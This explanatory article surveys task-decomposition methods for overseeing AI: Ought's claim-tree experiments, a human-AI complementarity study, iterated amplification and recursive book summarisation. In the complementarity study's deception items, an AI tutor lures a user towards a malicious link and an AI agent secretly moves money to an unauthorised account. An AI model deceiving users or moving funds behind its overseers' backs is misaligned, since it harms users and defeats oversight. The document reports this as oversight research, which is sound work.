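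These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and nobody reached a verdict on the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts explored a single branch and conceded the rest to each other. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and a dishonest expert could win because of one such mistake. Ought therefore planned to give each step to several people and combine their votes.

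### Film reviews, one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (William Saunders and colleagues, Ought, January 2020) describes a more controlled experiment. This time the experts wrote out each argument in full before anyone judged it, so no tree could become unmanageably large.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. For example, the claim might be that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a *claim tree*, an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. At depth 0, the tree contained only the claim. At depth 1, it also had quotations supporting the claim, and a second expert added quotations against it. Depth 2 added a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

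Each judge saw one step of a tree, without the review or the other steps. At the top of a depth-2 tree, the judge had to say how likely the main claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. Lower down, the judge saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. The experiment produced 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

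The system accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. Three measures describe its performance: *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that it accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all claims that it classified correctly.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
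| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover 51 trees, and those for depth 2 cover 49. Judges who saw only the claim did about as well as chance, which confirms that they couldn't guess the answer from general knowledge. The perfect precision at depth 0 is based on only two accepted claims. At depth 2, the system accepted one more correct claim and one fewer wrong claim than at depth 1, and Ought does not claim that the difference is significant. Some judges at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters, against 400 at depth 1, so the comparison slightly favours the deeper trees.

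These figures all depend on how Ought combined the judgements. It had to choose which judgement to use for each step, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and how high that judgement had to be for the step to pass. Ought made both choices after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.80. At depth 2, the best choice was to use almost the lowest judgement on each step and pass the step if that judgement was above 23 per cent. When Ought instead used the judgement a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required more than 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75 per cent, precision was also 0.60 and accuracy was 0.55.

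A supervisor of a real system would not know which claims were true, so they could not tune the settings this way. The experiment gives some evidence that judges of single steps can detect false claims, but 0.91 is not a fair estimate of their reliability on new claims. The claims were also easy by design, since Ought's staff wrote them to suit small trees.

The results were so sensitive to the settings because the judges disagreed widely, even about the same step with the same evidence. They also tended to believe what they read: for most steps the average judgement was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. Ought thought unclear instructions might explain some of the disagreement, but in many tasks it may be harder to remove. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research into whether a new AI agent is secretly working against its developers. One subtask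 might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that question. Experts could disagree about even this small subtask, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that relied on the experiment. The paper argues that decomposition is still useful if people can judge each subtask more easily than the whole, even if they get some subtasks wrong.

### Why judges passed false claims

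Ought examined nine trees in which a false claim had passed. In eight, judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One of these false claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described the heated reaction to it, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims established that the reviewer wanted people to see its politics, though together they seem to support the claim. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

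In other trees, the evidence appeared without the context that changed its meaning. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The claim seemed fairly plausible because the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer was actually mocking immature adults. Several remarks in the review make this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but the second expert could not fit enough of these remarks into a 200-character quotation.

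Ought describes this pattern with conditional probabilities. Let $S$ be the false claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text. Then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A judge who sees only the quotation $q$ and answers 60 per cent has reasoned well but is still badly misled, so the step is not checkable. Adding more judges who see the same quotation would not help. The context that cancels a quotation can be scattered across a whole review of about 5,000 characters, so somebody has to notice the relevant remarks and bring them together. If the expert arguing against the claim cannot do this within the rules, the judge cannot know that the remarks exist.

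True claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can give readers a good opinion of a film without writing a sentence of praise, for example by spending a paragraph on the small cruelties its heroine endures. A few short quotations from that paragraph don't have the same effect. Of twelve true claims that failed, six had indirect or ambiguous evidence like this, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight.

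Ought suggested two changes, neither of which it had tried. Experts could rebut a step with their own claim and evidence, which would let them say outright that evidence is missing. Trees could also have more and simpler steps, which would make each judgement easier but give judges more chances to make a mistake.

### The cost of rejecting a tree for one bad step

Ought calls its rule for accepting claims a *weakest-link* rule because the least convincing step decides the result. The rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary, since one false step can make the conclusion false. When a claim is rejected, a reviewer can start with the step that failed. But judges sometimes reject sound steps, and the chance of at least one such mistake rises with the size of the tree.

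Suppose judges pass each sound step 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A sound tree of four steps then passes with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and one of twenty steps with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the system rejects nearly nine out of ten sound arguments of that length. To pass 90 per cent of sound twenty-step trees, judges would have to pass each sound step about 99.5 per cent of the time. In Ought's experiment, ten of 24 true claims passed at depth 2. With about four steps a tree, this is consistent with each step passing around 81 per cent of the time.

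A longer tree does not in itself make an accepted claim more trustworthy, even though the claim has passed more checks. Suppose that half of all claims are true, that judges pass each sound step 90 per cent of the time, and that the tree for each false claim has exactly one bad step, which judges pass 40 per cent of the time. With four steps, a false claim passes with probability $0.4 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.29$, compared with 0.66 for a true one. With twenty steps, the probabilities are about 0.05 and 0.12. In both cases about 69 per cent of accepted claims are true, because each extra sound step leads judges to reject true and false claims at the same rate. Adding steps helps only if it makes each step simple enough that judges get better at telling good steps from bad.

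Voting can make judgements more reliable. If five people judge a sound step independently and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time. A sound twenty-step tree then passes about 84 per cent of the time, but checking it takes 100 judgements. Voting makes errors more likely when a step fools most people. If each judge has a 60 per cent chance of passing a bad step, a majority of five will pass it 68 per cent of the time. Ought's judges leaned towards believing false claims, which is why its best setting relied on the most sceptical person. Giving that person a veto catches more bad steps but also blocks more good ones.

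### People and AI working on parts of a task

By 2026 language models could do the dividing and combining that had taken up much of the volunteers' time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and an AI model could do better together than either did alone. They gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. More than 420 paid online participants answered the questions unaided, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

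On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9 per cent. Using the participants' answer where confidence ratings favoured it raised accuracy only to 69.3 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and confidence ratings were a poor guide to which ones. An earlier study, led by Rishub Jain in 2025, used only factual questions and found a larger gain, from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

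The researchers also tried dividing the questions the model was least confident about. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them all, and rated its confidence in each answer. Subtasks rated below 0.8, about one in five, went to a participant. GPT-5-mini then combined its own answers with the participants' to produce a final answer. Unlike Ought's judges, the 59 participants could see the original question and the whole list of subtasks. The experiment therefore tests whether people can usefully handle parts of a task, but not whether they can do so without seeing the rest.

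Converted from percentages into numbers of correct answers, the results on the 122 test questions were:

| Kind of question | Questions | People unaided | AI alone | Divided into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining facts (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Understanding long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
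| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception (three sources) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Overall, the divided version did worst, with 29.5 per cent correct, against 35.2 per cent for unaided people and 37.7 per cent for the model alone. The whole shortfall came from the questions about deception. On the other 105 questions, the divided version did best, with 36 right, against 34 for unaided people and 32 for the model. With so few questions of each kind, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

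Dividing the work seems to have helped most with factual questions in which one answer leads to the next, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of some other event. The model passed almost half of the subtasks from these questions to people, who could look up each fact separately. The gain on long stories has a different explanation, because the model passed only 0.5 per cent of those subtasks to people and the final score was the same as the model's own. Xu and colleagues credit the decomposition with directing attention to the relevant passages, but the model could evidently do as well without it.

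The science questions show that a model's confidence may be a poor guide to where people should look. Many of these questions required an expert to weigh several constraints at once, for instance when working out a molecule's structure, and the participants were not experts. But on some questions, GPT-5-mini gave every subtask a confidence of 0.9 or more and consulted nobody, and the final answer was wrong. The final step could not catch the error because it accepted the subanswers as they were.

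People may also be poor at correcting a model's subanswers. In another part of the study, participants saw the model's two most likely answers to a whole question before giving their own. They adopted a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. It is unclear whether dividing the task avoids this, because the paper is inconsistent about whether participants in the divided version saw the model's subanswers.

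The failures on deception came from how the tasks were divided. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. Participants had to judge whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and keeping cats out. In another case, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and confidently answered them all itself, but none was about whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious.

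A reviewer who checked those subanswers one at a time could have found them all correct. The fault was in the list of questions, and a person could have seen it only by comparing the list with the original task. Participants in the divided version could see both, but their job was to fill in answers, and they could not add a missing question. The researchers suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct when deception is at issue. As an alternative, they propose having people read the entire conversation with the suspicious passages marked.

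## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic problems, 2018

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried training a model on the answers that divided work produced, a step that none of the experiments with volunteers took. The problems were simple enough for a short computer program to divide. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues described the 2018 paper as the only one that had implemented iterated amplification.

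### The expert, the model and the imitator

In the composite system $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, the expert H breaks a question into subquestions for the model X, a neural network that at first gives random answers. H uses each answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives the final answer, which X learns to reproduce.

X needs far more examples than an expert could supply, so the researchers added a second network, H′, which learns to imitate H. It only has to learn which subquestion comes next and how to turn the subanswers into an answer, which takes much less data than learning to solve the whole problem. Four processes run at the same time:

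1. The system picks a question, H answers it with X's help, and the system stores a transcript of every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these transcripts to predict what H does next.
3. The system picks more questions, and H′ answers them with X's help. This time the system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X learns to go directly from those questions to those answers.

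The first two processes have to continue throughout training because X keeps changing. Early on, H mostly receives useless subanswers. An imitator trained only on H's responses to these would not have learned how to use the sensible ones that come later.

Every question is about some *context*, such as a table of values or a network of points. H can look up single facts in the context by asking *primitive questions*, which return the correct answer at once and never go to X. Unlike H and H′, X sees the whole context. It processes the context once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. Ought's volunteers, by contrast, each saw only a small piece of the material.

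### The thirteenth power of a permutation

One of the five problems concerns permutations. A permutation σ rearranges a set of elements, and $\sigma^k(x)$ is where element x ends up after k applications of σ. H works out high powers from lower ones:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

Suppose there are eight elements and σ moves them around a single loop, 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1. To find $\sigma^{13}(1)$, the composite needs two uses of the sixth power and one direct lookup:

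- H′ asks X for $\sigma^6(1)$, and X answers 3.
- H′ asks X for $\sigma^6(3)$, and X answers 8.
- H′ looks up $\sigma(8)$, which is 5, and gives 5 as the final answer.

X gave each sixth power directly. When $\sigma^6(1)$ is itself the question, H′ divides it into $\sigma^3(1)$, which is 2, and $\sigma^3(2)$, which is 3. A third power needs only lookups. For $\sigma^3(1)$, these are $\sigma(1) = 4$, $\sigma(4) = 7$ and $\sigma(7) = 2$.

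The full task tree for $\sigma^{13}(1)$ would have one question about the thirteenth power, two about the sixth and four about the third, with 13 lookups. The tree for the 63rd power, the highest in the experiment, would have 31 questions and 63 lookups. Training never builds these trees. It decomposes each question by only one level and relies on X having learned to answer the subquestions. This works only if the subquestions also appear as training questions, so the researchers drew about a fifth of the questions from each of the power ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63.

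### A target slightly ahead of the model

At first, the composite can reliably answer only questions about squares and cubes, because these need no help from X. Once X has learned them, the composite can use X's answers to work out powers from 4 to 7. X then learns those, and the composite moves on to powers from 8 to 15. At each stage the composite is slightly better than X alone because it combines several of X's answers, and every improvement in X also improves the composite. The researchers built the composite from a running average of recent versions of X, to keep the answers X was learning from steady.

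AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a similar loop. A search through possible moves improves on the network's play, and the network learns to imitate the result. Unlike iterated amplification, AlphaZero also has an outside measure of success, because the rules of the game determine who won. Permutation powering doesn't require such a measure, because the lookups and H's rule together determine the answer to every question. Every chain of questions ends in lookups, so X and the composite could agree completely only on the correct answers.

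Training began with permutations of eight elements and worked up to 64, moving on whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the composite's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. A mistake in H's rule could therefore go unnoticed. If H forgot the extra lookup for odd powers, the composite would return the second power when asked for the third and the fourth when asked for the sixth, and X could learn to reproduce these wrong answers perfectly.

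Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested a faulty rule of this kind. Their method is a close successor to the 2018 one. A network answers the parts of a harder problem, a rule combines the answers into a label, and the network trains on that label. For addition, the rule adds blocks of digits separately and writes the sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, the blocks give 33 and 77, so the label is 3377, which is correct. For 1160 + 2245, they give 33 and 105, so the label is 33105, but the true sum is 3405. A reviewer who checked the two subanswers would find both correct, because the fault is in how the rule combines them.

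Training on these labels helped at first and then made the network worse. When the researchers removed every example with a carry between blocks, the network began improving again. It could even solve test sums with such carries, perhaps because it had generalised from carries inside the blocks. But this fix requires knowing where the rule fails.

In another task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule split the string in two and took the longer of the two halves' longest runs, which misses any run that crosses the join. Splitting 0111111200 in the middle gives 01111 and 11200, so the rule gives a run of four instead of six. Filtering out such cases removed the false labels, but it also left no examples in which the string's longest run was longer than those in its halves. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than either half's longest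 run, accuracy was close to zero with or without the filter. Overall accuracy was still high, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem.

### Five problems and their cost

The 2018 experiment used these five problems, each with its own program as H:

| Problem | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k applications of σ? | Apply half the power twice, with an extra lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
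| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Look up its definition and ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a directed network? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |
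| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

On all five problems, X, the model trained by iterated amplification, came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the true answers, and at worst needed modestly more training steps. The aim was to match ordinary training with less information. OpenAI wrote that the problems have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

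The method took about twice as much computation per question as training on ready-made answers, because producing an answer takes about as much computation as training X on it. The composite calls X and H′ between three and ten times to produce an answer, and X then trains on that answer about ten times. The researchers produced the answers on a separate machine while X trained, which avoided a longer wait.

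Iterated amplification reduced the expert's work. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while H supplied at most 24,000 decompositions. X still trained on a very large number of question-and-answer pairs, but H′ and X produced them. At a minute each, 24,000 decompositions would take a person 400 hours, which is feasible for a small team. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more, since imitating how a person divides a question might require a high-quality language model.

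The table simplifies the shortest path decomposition. To find the first point on the path from x to y, H asks X the same question, unchanged. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and normally keeps the one that seems closer to the goal. This can work in training because a random neighbour will sometimes be better than X's current answer, and X then learns from the improvement. But the task tree never ends, so it can't be written out in full even in principle, and nobody could trace an error down to the leaves.

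### Errors that grow from level to level

A composite that relies on X's answers also inherits X's mistakes. Suppose X is right 99 per cent of the time on the simplest questions, a question at the next level needs two correct subanswers, and mistakes are independent. The composite is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If X copies the composite exactly, accuracy falls to about 96 per cent at the level after that and 92 per cent at the third:

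$$0.99^2 \approx 0.98, \qquad 0.99^4 \approx 0.96, \qquad 0.99^8 \approx 0.92.$$

Permutation powering has one more level, at which accuracy would be 85 per cent. Accuracy is lower still if X also copies one answer in a hundred wrongly at each level. The 63rd power is then correct only if all 31 questions in its full tree are answered correctly, which has a probability of $0.99^{31}$, or about 0.73.

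Measurements on permutation powering show this kind of loss on a smaller scale. At every level, X was less accurate than the composite it was learning from, and the composite was slightly less accurate than X was one level down. But errors at the lower levels did not last. Accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approached 100 per cent, which improved the labels for the fourth to seventh powers, and then for the levels above. The system also discarded each label after about ten uses, so X did not keep learning from answers that an earlier, weaker version had helped to produce. This turnover is probably important to how training repairs errors, although the experiment did not test it separately.

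X may also avoid copying some of the composite's mistakes. In a later project on unreliable overseers, an independent researcher got the 2018 code running and found that X could become more reliable than the composite that trained it. This may be because scattered errors follow no pattern for a network to learn. The model was tiny and the tasks were easy, and the researcher drew few other conclusions from the experiment.

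Shin and colleagues give a general limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong, ξ the chance that the rule would give a wrong label even with correct subanswers, and ρ the chance that the final label is wrong. Then

$$\rho \le \varepsilon + \xi.$$

This holds whether or not the mistakes are independent. The combined label is therefore more reliable than the network's direct answer whenever ε + ξ is smaller than the direct answer's error rate, so even quite poor labels can be worth learning from.

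In one experiment, networks had to find routes through grids of connected rooms. Training started with one room and added another in each of twelve rounds. A network that began with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9 per cent on grids of two to thirteen rooms. One that began with 79.9 per cent averaged only 19.4 per cent. If each network had kept its starting accuracy in every room, independently of the others, the averages would have been about 96 and 25 per cent. The stronger network fell further short of this estimate, so errors in its starting skill do not explain the whole loss. Imperfect learning from the combined labels probably contributed.

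Some networks can learn to solve harder problems without decomposition. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues had networks answer slightly harder problems directly and then train on their own answers. A network that started with additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, reached 100 digits almost without error. On multiplication and mazes, errors built up over successive rounds until the method failed. Filtering the answers by length or by majority vote made it work again. Shin and colleagues found that training on direct answers brought little or no progress on their addition task, but they lengthened the numbers by two digits a round, whereas Lee and colleagues added one. Decomposition may matter most when the network cannot answer the next problem directly even some of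 the time.

Voting can also stop errors from growing in a system that still breaks tasks into steps when it is used. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method in which a language model answers each small step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Without voting, a model that failed one step in a million would finish a million steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. With voting, if each vote is right nine times out of ten and the wrong votes on a step all give the same answer, requiring a nine-vote lead would give a 99.7 per cent chance of finishing without error, as long as the votes are independent.

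### What the 2018 experiment did not test

H was a hand-written program in all five tasks, so no human decomposed anything. The answers were also known, which made accuracy easy to measure but meant that nobody tried the method on the tasks it was designed for. Christiano and colleagues say their results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy decompositions people might produce. OpenAI planned to use people later.

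The test was simplified in two other ways. First, the researchers trained a new network for each problem, and most of the subquestions were smaller versions of the original question. A transit planner, by contrast, would ask about construction costs, passengers and interest rates, so a single assistant would have to be good at all of them. Second, the researchers could choose a range of questions in advance that covered every subquestion H would ask. For an open-ended task, the designers would have to work out what that range should be.

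Later work uses more realistic tasks, but the decompositions are still supplied in advance. Shin and colleagues trained language models on questions such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", using a dataset that already divides each question into steps. Training on labels made by combining the answers to these steps improved accuracy at all three model sizes, even though only 45 per cent of the smallest model's labels and 65 per cent of the largest's were correct in the first round. In a programming task, models learned to chain text-processing commands from labels made by joining single commands. They averaged 88 per cent on chains of commands that had appeared together in this training, but only 46 per cent on chains of commands that had appeared only singly. Shin and colleagues leave open how a system could find good decompositions itself. *Superalignment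 with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI to divide them into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. People would no longer have to divide the tasks, but the quality of the decomposition would depend on the system being supervised.

### The hierarchy disappears

The third of the four processes saves a question and its final answer but not the subquestions between them, so the hierarchy is, as Christiano and colleagues write, "discarded as an artifact of training". In the example above, X would learn that $\sigma^{13}(1)$ is 5, but that training example would not show that the sixth power was used to find the answer.

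X is also unlikely to run through the whole tree internally. It has six layers for reading the context and three for answering questions, too few to follow 63 lookups one after another. It might work out some powers of the permutation while reading the context, or use the fact that the loop has eight elements, so thirteen steps lead to the same place as five. Christiano and colleagues did not investigate which method X had learned. However, Evans and colleagues point out that an exponentially large tree of calls can't, in general, be compressed into one call, and that a small standard network can't learn to multiply large integers in a single pass, even when trained on the true answers.

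Christiano and colleagues consider X's freedom to depart from the tree important to the method's usefulness. X may learn to consider an interesting problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately. X does not use the hierarchy after training, unlike the model that OpenAI later trained to summarise books.

Shin and colleagues moved further from the hierarchy by using combined labels only to prepare a network for training on outcomes. One task was to apply five operations to a string in sequence. A network rewarded only for correct results never produced one, so it received no reward. After brief training on combined labels, of which 77 per cent were correct, another network succeeded often enough to learn steadily from the same rewards. The decomposition made the first successes possible, but after that the training signal depended only on whether the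 result was correct.

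## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

The 2018 system used its decomposition only in training, but a later system from OpenAI also uses it when it runs. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a whole book. The model learned only these subtasks, so it has to build the whole tree of summaries for each book, and every intermediate summary remains available. A reader can trace a sentence in the final summary back to the passage behind it. The model is long out of date as a summariser, but it is still a clear example of a trained system whose intermediate steps people can read.

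### From 200 passages to one summary

GPT-3 could read at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or roughly 1,500 words of English, whereas the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program therefore cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The model then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and kept summarising the results in groups of up to eight until only one summary was left. An average book had about 200 passage summaries, 20 summaries at the next level, and a few more between those and the final one.

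A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without what came before it. The model's input therefore also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. For pages 5 and 6, the input might be the full text of those pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4. It never included anything from later in the book.

Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. Every node had the same kind of task, so one model could do them all. Nobody had to work out how to divide a book, so the experiment did not test whether people or models can find good decompositions. The researchers also left out distillation, which would have trained a single model to go directly from book to summary. That model would have needed a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) and saved little computation, because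 most of the computation happens at the leaves.

### Feedback on one node at a time

Paid labellers provided two kinds of training data. For demonstrations, they read the input to one node and wrote a summary for the model to imitate. For comparisons, they read the input and chose the better of two summaries by the model. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the summariser then trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the second model scored highly.

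The labellers did not have to read the book. At a leaf, they needed about two and a half minutes to read the passage, then four minutes to write a summary or one and a half to compare two. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour. In the time they spent producing about 100,000 judgements and demonstrations for single nodes, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

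Above the leaves, labellers judged each new summary only against the model-written summaries it was based on. If a lower summary wrongly reported a character's death, a higher summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. During training, no reward passed from one node to another. This is process supervision at the level of the tree, but it also means that a leaf summary got no reward for keeping a detail that would matter ten chapters later.

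### How good were the summaries?

The researchers tested the system with the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. This check required people who had read the whole book, so it would be impossible for a task beyond human scale.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, which the paper describes as similar to the average for human summaries, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. The abstract refers to about 5 per cent of books, but the results count summaries, and each version of the model wrote three per book. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

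The researchers trained models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone in the larger model and helped less in the smaller one. The paper includes summaries of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who survives a plane crash. The summary from the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 6. The imitation model's summary, which kept repeating that the boy was famous for surviving, scored 1. This gap is not typical, because the researchers picked the book for having a summary that scored 6.

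Training on more of the tree did not help. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary combining them did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. One possible reason is that feedback became less reliable towards the root, since labellers agreed less when the summaries they were given made less sense.

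Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than summaries at any single level. This fits with errors accumulating, because people who had read the book noticed mistakes that a labeller at a single node would have accepted as part of the input.

Another test used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model received summaries in place of the full text. The scores below measure how far the wording of its answers overlaps with that of reference answers:

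| What the question-answering model read | Score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| 175B model's summaries from one level below the root, trained on the opening only | 21.6 |
| 175B model's summaries from one level below the root, trained on the full tree | 21.0 |
| 175B model's final summary, trained on the full tree | 18.5 |
| 6B model's summaries from one level below the root, trained on the full tree | 17.0 |
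| Passages from the full text, in the best earlier system | 32.0 |

The last step of summarising evidently removed some of the answers. OpenAI corrected its original claim about this test after learning that earlier work had done better.

The summaries' worst weakness was poor coherence. Many read like lists of events, and labellers most often complained that the model confused characters. In a summary of *In an Instant*, a novel narrated by a girl who dies in a crash, the model had her friend Mo die instead. Mo appears at a wedding later in the same summary, so even someone who had not read the novel could see that something was wrong. Other summaries missed the main point, including one of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

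### Following a sentence down to its passage

OpenAI published sample trees for books in the public domain. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the tree for *Romeo and Juliet* condenses the play's 25,433 words into 72 passage summaries totalling 5,809 words, then seven summaries totalling 692, and then a final summary of 116. To trace a sentence in the final summary, a reader looks for its source among the seven summaries, then among the ten or so below the right one, and then in a passage of about 350 words. This means reading about 2,000 words, less than a tenth of the play.

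Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* quotes a lower-level summary from the balcony scene. In it, Juliet asks Romeo whether he is Romeo and a Montague, and he replies that he is neither. In Shakespeare's text, he says he is neither if she dislikes either name. The model dropped the condition, which turned an offer to give up his name into a denial of who he is. Comparing the summary with the passage reveals the error, but someone working higher in the tree has only the summary to read.

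The paper also prints a final summary of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which begins with Harry living with his aunt and uncle because his parents died in a car crash. In the novel, the car crash is a lie that his aunt and uncle have told him, and he later learns that the wizard Voldemort murdered his parents. The paper does not print the rest of this tree, but a reviewer who had it could work through three possibilities:

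- The summary of the passage in which Harry's aunt mentions the crash gives her story as fact. The fault is then at that leaf.
- The leaf summary attributes the story to her, but a summary further up leaves this out. The fault is then at the higher node.
- Both accounts of the deaths reach the same node, and the model keeps the false one. The fault is then in how that node combined them.

Sometimes a reviewer can trace an error to the right leaf, but the summary there was reasonable given its input. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given too little of it and described a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only the same text might well have accepted this, so the step could not be reliably checked from that text alone. The guidelines let summarisers mark a doubtful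 reading with "[maybe]", but this helps only if they notice that it is doubtful.

A trace can also end at a node whose input does not contain the fact. When the model summarised a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still used the name Voldemort, which had been replaced, evidently because it remembered the original. A reader can use the tree to spot this kind of addition, because the name appears in a summary but not in the text below it. If the model remembers something that is also in the text, a reader cannot tell which source it used.

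### A detail that nobody kept

An omission from the final summary is harder for a reviewer to trace than a false sentence, because there is no sentence to start from. Suppose an early passage in a detective novel mentions that the gardener signs for a parcel with his left hand. The passage is mainly about a quarrel over a will, so its summary leaves out the signature. Near the end of the book, the reader learns that the murderer was left-handed.

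No later step can recover the signature. Let $p$ be the passage, $p'$ the same passage without the signature, and $s$ the function that turns a passage into its leaf summary. If

$$s(p) = s(p'),$$

every node above receives the same text in both cases. With the same random choices, the model will write the same final summary whether or not the clue was in the book. The earlier summaries that it sees as context don't help, because they have lost the clue too. The final summary can mention the signature only if a later passage repeats it or the model already knows the book.

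Every node meets the labellers' standard. The leaf summary covers what matters most in its passage, and every higher summary is faithful to its input. The failure comes from the decomposition, which required someone to decide what was important in a passage before anyone could know what would matter later. A reviewer with only the tree would have no reason to look for the missing clue, though one who has read the novel could find the leaf that left it out.

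Wu and colleagues considered judging each summary against all the text it covered, with labellers returning to the original when needed. The leaf summary would still pass, because the quarrel was the most important part of its passage. A labeller working on a higher-level summary could restore the clue, but only after learning that it mattered and searching the text again. The researchers chose the simpler standard because GPT-3 could not process enough text and the alternative would have made the labellers' work harder.

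They also describe a case that is harder to fix. A book's main theme might be a growing love or resentment that shows only in small hints across many chapters, each too slight to include in a summary of its own chapter.

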